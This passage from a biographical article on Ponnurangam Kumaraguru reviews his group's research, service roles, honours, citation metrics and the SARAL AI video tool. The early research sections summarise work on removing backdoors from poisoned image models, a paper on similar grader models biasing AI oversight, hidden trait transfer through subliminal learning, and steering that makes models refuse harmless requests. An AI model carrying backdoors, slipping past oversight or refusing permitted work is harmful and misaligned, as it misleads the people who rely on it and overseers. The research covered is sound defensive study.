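The most important result is that retraining failed. Only 500 images were poisoned, so a developer who had found almost 80% of them would have missed just over 100 out of 50,000, and those were enough to keep the backdoor working. Any method that merely imitates retraining has the same weakness.

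Selective Synaptic Dampening avoids it by editing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. For each weight, it calculates the ratio of the weight's effect on errors in the identified data to its effect on errors in the remaining data, and shrinks the weight if that ratio is above a threshold. In the poisoned model, a few weights had extreme ratios, some around 800, so the method could find the backdoor and weaken it. In the confusion test, no ratio reached 200. The damage there was apparently spread over many weights, so there was no small group for the method to shrink.

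The successful repair reduced retained accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 90.5% to 81.6%, a loss few developers would accept in a working product. Goel and colleagues fairly count the result as proof that correction from a small sample is possible, but none of the five methods handled both kinds of damage.

The team also tested poisoning on PCam, a set of lymph node scans labelled for the presence of cancer. Dampening again worked when few of the poisoned images had been identified, and Scrub did well too. PCam has only two possible labels, so pushing a model away from the wrong answer pushes it towards the right one. Scrub's success should therefore not carry over to tasks with many labels.

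The experiments assumed that the identified images were a random sample of the bad ones, as they would be if staff carefully audited a random part of the data. This may make the problem easier than it is in practice, because an automatic detector would tend to catch the most obvious cases, and the ones it missed might behave differently. The experiments also left out clean images flagged by mistake, attackers who know which unlearning method the developer will use, and language models.

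### Hazardous knowledge, graphs, steering and oversight

Unlearning can also remove information that is accurate but dangerous. The WMDP benchmark measures how much hazardous knowledge a language model has, and its researchers tested unlearning as a way to reduce it. ICML, a major machine learning conference, accepted the work in 2024. Kumaraguru calls it "our" benchmark in the Talk Zero abstract, but in March 2024 Precog described the study as showcasing Goel's internship work, so Goel probably made the group's main contribution.

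Cognac (2025) extends corrective unlearning to graph neural networks, which learn from items and the links between them, such as accounts in a social network. Because these models combine information from neighbouring items, one manipulated account can distort what the model learns about the accounts around it, and deleting that account's record may not remove the distortion. Precog students did much of the preparatory work. The group had a workshop paper on checking graph unlearning methods in June 2024, and Varshita Kolipaka, who had helped with the illustrations for *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, defended a master's thesis on corrective unlearning for graphs in July 2025.

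Steering changes a language model's behaviour by altering the vectors, or long lists of numbers, that the model computes from text before it produces its next word. In a 2024 paper, also at ICML, the group studied affine steering, which replaces a vector *h* with *Wh + b*, where *W* is a fixed matrix and *b* a fixed vector. According to Precog, the aim was to reduce bias and toxicity. Steering can have side effects, such as making a model refuse harmless requests, which the group addressed in a 2026 workshop paper on a method called OPIUM.

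*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) concerns the growing use of language models to grade or supervise other models. In the Talk Zero abstract, Kumaraguru says the paper shows that similarity between models can bias these judgments. A grader with the same blind spots as the model it checks may approve that model's errors.

In a later legal paper from the group, legal experts and a language model both assessed the output of SCALE, a system that helps language models reason from earlier court cases. Their assessments agreed only weakly to moderately, according to the abstract published by Precog, which is a separate reason for caution. The experts preferred SCALE to the simpler systems tested, and the gains were especially strong for smaller models. Kumaraguru is the last of the paper's five authors, a position that computer scientists often give to a supervisor.

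### Research in 2026

Corrective unlearning has begun to influence work outside the group. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) adopts Goel and colleagues' definition and their argument against treating retraining as the ideal.

Researchers have also applied unlearning to image generators, to stop them from producing a particular concept. Precog entered a 2026 competition on this with MapRoute++, and Kumaraguru is the last of the four authors. The competition's score combines how well a method erases the concept, retains everything else and resists attempts to bring the concept back, so a method cannot do well simply by damaging the model. MapRoute++ beat the best existing method by an average of 12.1% across five categories of concept. The test used Stable Diffusion v1.4, an image generator from 2022, and the result may not carry over to newer ones.

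The group's NeurIPS 2026 workshop paper, *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues), shows how hard it can be to find the data that needs correcting. In subliminal learning, a language model picks up a trait from training data that has no obvious connection to it. One model can pass a preference to another this way, and a person reading the data would see nothing to remove. The researchers tried to trace the trait back to the responsible data mathematically. Kumaraguru is fourth of the eight authors. The second, Sweta Jena, also led a Precog paper on robots.

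They tested three tracing methods on three models and removed the data each method identified as responsible. According to the abstract on Precog's site, one method, EK-FAC, prevented a significant part of the effect when the team filtered out individual tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. The other two did little. All three mostly did worse than an existing technique that needs access to alternative versions of the model that produced the data, which a developer may not have. Every method worked less well when the team removed whole training examples, and success varied between models and preferences for reasons the team could not identify. This is a serious problem for corrective unlearning, which assumes the developer can identify at least some of the bad data.

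Other 2026 papers continue the group's interest in fairness. For ImplicitBBQ, Vedula and colleagues tested 11 language models with questions that implied a person's identity through culturally associated characteristics instead of stating it. Kumaraguru is fourth of the five authors. In ambiguous situations, the models with publicly available weights showed over six times as much bias when the identity was implied as when it was explicit, so testing only with explicit labels would have missed most of the bias. Giving the models worked examples cut implicit bias by 84%, but caste bias remained four times as high as bias on any other dimension.

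GridVQA-X tests tools meant to explain how models reach their answers about images. It uses two models with the same architecture, one trained to reason about where objects are and the other to rely on shortcuts. A reliable tool should give different explanations for the two, but widely used tools could not distinguish them. Kumaraguru is again fourth of five authors.

The robot paper applies steering to a model that turns images and instructions into movements. Jena and colleagues strengthened the concept "fast" inside the model and cut task completion time by 0.5 to 1.42 seconds. The success rate improved only at certain steering strengths, so anyone using the method would have to find a safe setting first.

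## Professional service, honours and present posts

In summer 2020, while still a professor at IIIT Delhi, Kumaraguru joined ACM India's elected council. The council organises conferences, summer schools, awards and travel grants, and supports local chapters. In 2024 India had 274 active student chapters and 29 professional ones.

### From council member to president

A notice by ACM India (2022) gives his first term as 1 July 2020 to 30 June 2024. The council divides its work among committees, each chaired by a council member. Kumaraguru chaired the publicity committee for two years and then, from July 2022, the research facilitation committee, which supports doctoral students.

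In 2024 he stood for a second term, ending in June 2028. ACM India (2024) listed 17 candidates, and professional members living in India could vote until 5 June. His statement, in ACM India's *Candidate for Executive Council Member*, is mostly about doctoral students. He wanted to expand the council's mentoring programmes, revive its workshops and meetups, and match new PhD graduates with employers, which he called "Tinder-ing". He also proposed road shows to promote the ACM, closer links between student and professional chapters in the same city, and discussions of academic policy with the bodies that regulate and accredit Indian colleges.

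IndiaBioscience, a science networking site, and his own biography of January 2026 both describe him as vice president, so he evidently won a seat. The council's officers normally serve two years from 1 July, as they did after the election that ACM India (2020) announced, so he was probably vice president from 2024 to 2026. ACM lists his predecessor, Meenakshi D'Souza of IIIT Bangalore, as president for the same two years.

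By July 2026 his research group, Precog, had changed his title to president on its page. The ACM's dates support the timing but do not confirm the title. On the usual schedule, his presidency would end on 30 June 2028.

### The doctoral programmes

Many Indian doctoral students work at colleges with little research experience and few specialists in their area, so Kumaraguru's committee ran several programmes to connect them with researchers elsewhere. According to IIIT Hyderabad's *Research Inclusivity*, he was instrumental in setting up the PhD Clinic in 2020 and the Anveshan Setu fellowship (roughly, "research bridge") in 2021. The other two programmes in this table are Research Opportunities in Computer Science (ROCS) and Academic Research and Careers for Students (ARCS).

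| Programme | What it offers | Participation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PhD Clinic | One-to-one advice from an expert whom the student chooses | 40 mentors, more than 350 students and more than 75 sessions, as of the 2023–24 report |
| Anveshan Setu | At least four weeks at a mentor's institution | 46 fellowships for 2024–25; 34 fellows in the first half of 2025 |
| ROCS | One-day events that introduce undergraduates to research | More than 950 students at six events, October 2023 to April 2024 |
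| ARCS | An annual symposium where doctoral students present their work | 75 posters in February 2024 |

Most of the figures come from ACM India's 2023–24 annual report. The count of 34 fellows comes from ACM India (2025), written when a second call for applications was about to open, so the count does not show that the fellowship shrank.

PhD Clinic mentors set aside a few hours a month for online conversations, while an Anveshan Setu fellow works alongside a mentor in person. At ARCS, students present research that a conference or journal has already accepted. In 2024 the organisers chose 26 posters from 63 open submissions and invited another 49. Each student also had 60 seconds to present the work on stage, and the organisers paid for travel and accommodation.

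Kumaraguru shared the work of running the four programmes, though his candidacy statement describes him as leading all of them. His committee had 17 members. One of them, Niharika Sachdeva, an early doctoral graduate of Precog, helped run the PhD Clinic. Two other researchers chaired ARCS 2024.

The figures measure participation, not whether anyone's research improved. They also suggest many Clinic students get little mentoring, since about 75 sessions cannot have reached most of the 350 students.

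Kumaraguru's plan to attract more applications to the council's research facilitation grant is also questionable. The grant helps with publication charges and travel to invitation-only workshops, and the committee had accepted 8 of 41 applications. Without more money, wider publicity could mainly produce more rejections, unless many of the earlier applicants were ineligible. The committee did plan to ask for a larger budget for its separate travel grants, for which it had approved 83 of 498 applications, with some still under review.

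### The committee on non-personal data

Kumaraguru also served on an eight-member government committee led by Kris Gopalakrishnan, a co-founder of the software company Infosys. India's information technology ministry set up the committee in September 2019 to recommend rules for non-personal data. This is data that does not identify anyone, such as weather readings, traffic flows and customer records with all identifying details removed.

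The government was already preparing a law on personal data. The committee dealt instead with data that a few large companies held and that smaller firms, researchers and public bodies could use but had no way to obtain. In its first report, in July 2020, the committee divided non-personal data into public, community and private data. It proposed that a community, such as the residents of a city, should have rights over data about itself and exercise them through a trustee. Companies that handled large amounts of data would have to register and disclose what kinds they collected. A new authority would enforce the rules and settle disputes over requests for data.

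Businesses objected that compulsory sharing would take away the value of data they had paid to collect. Privacy was another concern, because combining several anonymous data sets can sometimes identify the people in them. The committee's revised report of December 2020 narrowed the scheme, concentrating on "high-value datasets" for public purposes and dropping the proposal to make companies share data with one another for business purposes.

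Parliament did not adopt the scheme. A parliamentary committee recommended in December 2021 that one law should cover both personal and non-personal data, but the government withdrew the bill in August 2022. Parliament later passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, which covers only personal data. A draft government policy of 2022 took up the idea of sharing non-personal data but made it voluntary for companies.

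Kumaraguru's biography mentions the committee in one sentence, as one of his advisory roles. The committee's members issued their proposals jointly, so the reports do not show which ideas were his. His privacy research and his experience collecting data from social networks were both relevant to the committee's work.

### Honours

The ACM made Kumaraguru a Distinguished Member in 2021, a grade above Senior Member and below Fellow. The ACM limits the grade to the top 10% of its members and requires at least 15 years of professional experience and significant achievements in computing. According to IIIT Hyderabad's *Prof. PK featured in People of ACM*, he received it for "outstanding engineering contributions to computing". The ACM published an interview with him in 2022.

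He is a speaker in two ACM programmes. The international Distinguished Speaker programme sends lecturers to universities, companies and ACM chapters, and the Eminent Speaker programme sends them to chapters in India. For both, the ACM selects people it considers knowledgeable and capable speakers. Precog also lists him as a speaker at TEDx, whose local events are organised independently under licence from TED.

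In September 2025, IIIT Hyderabad announced that Kumaraguru had been elected a Fellow of the Indian National Academy of Engineering (*Prof. Ponnurangam Kumaraguru*, 2025). The announcement cites his research, contributions to engineering education and leadership. New fellows are elected by existing ones, who are senior engineers from many fields, most of them outside computing.

### Citation rankings and counts

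Precog also states that Stanford University listed him among the "World's 2% Scientists" in November 2020. The list is not a Stanford award, and nobody applies for it or reviews the scientists' work. John Ioannidis, a professor at Stanford, compiles it with colleagues from Scopus, a citation database owned by the publisher Elsevier. They give each scientist a composite score from six measures:

- total citations;
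- the h-index, which is the largest number *h* such that *h* of the person's papers each have at least *h* citations;
- a version of the h-index that divides credit among co-authors;
- citations to papers the person wrote alone;
- citations to papers with the person as sole or first author;
- citations to papers with the person as sole, first or last author.

The score is the sum of the six after scaling:

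c = Σ ln(1 + xᵢ) / ln(1 + max xᵢ), summed over i = 1 to 6

Here xᵢ is the scientist's value on a measure and max xᵢ is the highest value any scientist has. Each measure therefore adds between 0 and 1, and the logarithm stops a few very highly cited papers from dominating the total. The list includes the top 100,000 scientists by this score and anyone else in the top 2% of their subfield. The final measure includes papers on which Kumaraguru is the last author. Papers on which he is fourth of five authors, like several of Precog's recent papers, count only towards the first three measures.

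There are separate lists for a whole career and for citations received in a single year, and Precog's description could refer to either. The difference matters because one popular topic can put someone on the single-year list.

Citation counts also depend on the database. IRINS lists 3,584 citations and an h-index of 27 for Kumaraguru from Scopus, but 2,260 citations and an h-index of 21 from Crossref. Scopus covers journals and conference proceedings that Elsevier has selected, while Crossref relies on the reference lists publishers submit. Google Scholar's totals are usually higher because it searches the web automatically and also counts citations in theses, preprints and reports, though it picks up more duplicates and errors. The difference tends to be large in computer science, where researchers often cite preprints and workshop papers. The IRINS figures may also be out of date, since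 the profile still places Kumaraguru at IIIT Delhi.

### Present posts

Kumaraguru's main post is his professorship at IIIT Hyderabad. Precog also lists him as a visiting scientist at the Anusandhan National Research Foundation (ANRF) and as adjunct faculty at IIT Madras, IIT Hyderabad and his former institute, IIIT Delhi. The IITs are national engineering institutes, separate from the IIITs.

The ANRF post is probably recent, since his January 2026 biography mentions the foundation's support for a project but no position there. His 2024 candidacy statement includes only the IIIT Delhi post, so the one at IIT Hyderabad is probably newer.

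Sources differ on his title at IIT Madras. Jain wrote in November 2022 that the data science centre RBCDSAI had recently appointed him an associate researcher. Kumaraguru's IIT Madras profile now lists him as an associate faculty fellow of that centre and of the Centre for Responsible AI. "Adjunct" may be a looser name for this fellowship or a separate appointment.

He also sits on the senates of two universities in Jaipur, JK Lakshmipat University and the LNM Institute of Information Technology. The LNM senate approves syllabuses and is responsible for the standards of teaching and research, according to IIIT Hyderabad.

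### SARAL AI

The ANRF supports SARAL AI, a free, open-source tool that turns research papers into short videos and other formats. *Saral* is Hindi for "simple", and Vikaspedia's *Saral AI* expands the name as Simplified And Automated Research Amplification and Learning. Kumaraguru leads the work at IIIT Hyderabad, with two project leaders, Lakshmanan Natraj and Rahul Sundar, and three developers. The idea came partly from Google's NotebookLM, which turns documents into podcasts. The team chose video because researchers already present their papers with slides. The first version probably came out in July 2025, around the time of a report in Hyderabad Mail.

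A user uploads a paper's PDF or LaTeX source files, or gives a link to the paper on the preprint server arXiv. Language models such as Gemini, Claude and GPT then summarise the paper as slides that follow its usual sections, from introduction to conclusion. The user can edit the bullet points and add figures from the paper. Speech software from Sarvam, an Indian AI company, reads the script in a male or female voice, and SARAL combines the audio and slides into a three- to four-minute video. Users can also download the slides and audio separately.

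The first version had static slides and 11 languages. Students asked for posters, which Kumaraguru said were difficult because everything has to fit on one page. *SARAL AI*, a seminar abstract from January 2026 (Kumaraguru, 2026), lists posters, podcasts, reels and social media posts as available formats, and patents as another possible input.

Precog now lists 19 languages for video: English and 18 of the 22 languages that India's constitution officially recognises, including small ones such as Bodo and Santali. The science minister, Jitendra Singh, also gives the number of Indian languages as 18 in News On AIR's *ANRF developed SARAL AI to convert complex research publications* (2026). The broadcaster credits the tool to the ANRF alone, but IIIT Hyderabad's more specific account describes the foundation's role as guidance.

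Nobody involved has published a measure of SARAL's accuracy. A language model could make errors when summarising a paper, and the system could mistranslate technical terms. Authors can correct the summary in the editing step, but this step is a weaker safeguard against translation errors because few authors could check a narration in all 19 languages. Specialists could test accuracy by comparing the finished videos with the papers, separately for each language.

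The evidence of use is also thin, though institutions have begun to use the tool. IIT Kanpur's *Resources* offers it to researchers. In September 2026, IANS's *‘SARAL AI’ to help researchers and institutions take their work beyond papers* reported that the National Institute of Science Communication and Policy Research, a government institute, was adopting it to make videos from journal articles. Singh and the ANRF's chief executive had both encouraged the institute to use SARAL, so its interest was at least partly prompted by others. More than 90 people, including journal editors, attended a workshop there, but attendance is little evidence of how many videos people make or watch.

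Madhuri Kankipati, an independent researcher and translator, argues in *Knowledge Without Consent* that the government announced the SARAL tool without rules on consent, attribution or payment for authors. She expects SARAL to be trained on Indian scholars' work and points out that European Union law lets authors opt out of such use. She also doubts that India's copyright exception for "fair dealing" clearly covers large-scale automated summaries.

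In its published design, SARAL sends papers to existing models and does not train its own, so the objection about training does not apply. The objection about consent is stronger. Precog invites people to convert any paper they are reading, so a user can make and share a video of someone else's research without asking the author. The author may have no chance to correct a mistake before the video circulates.
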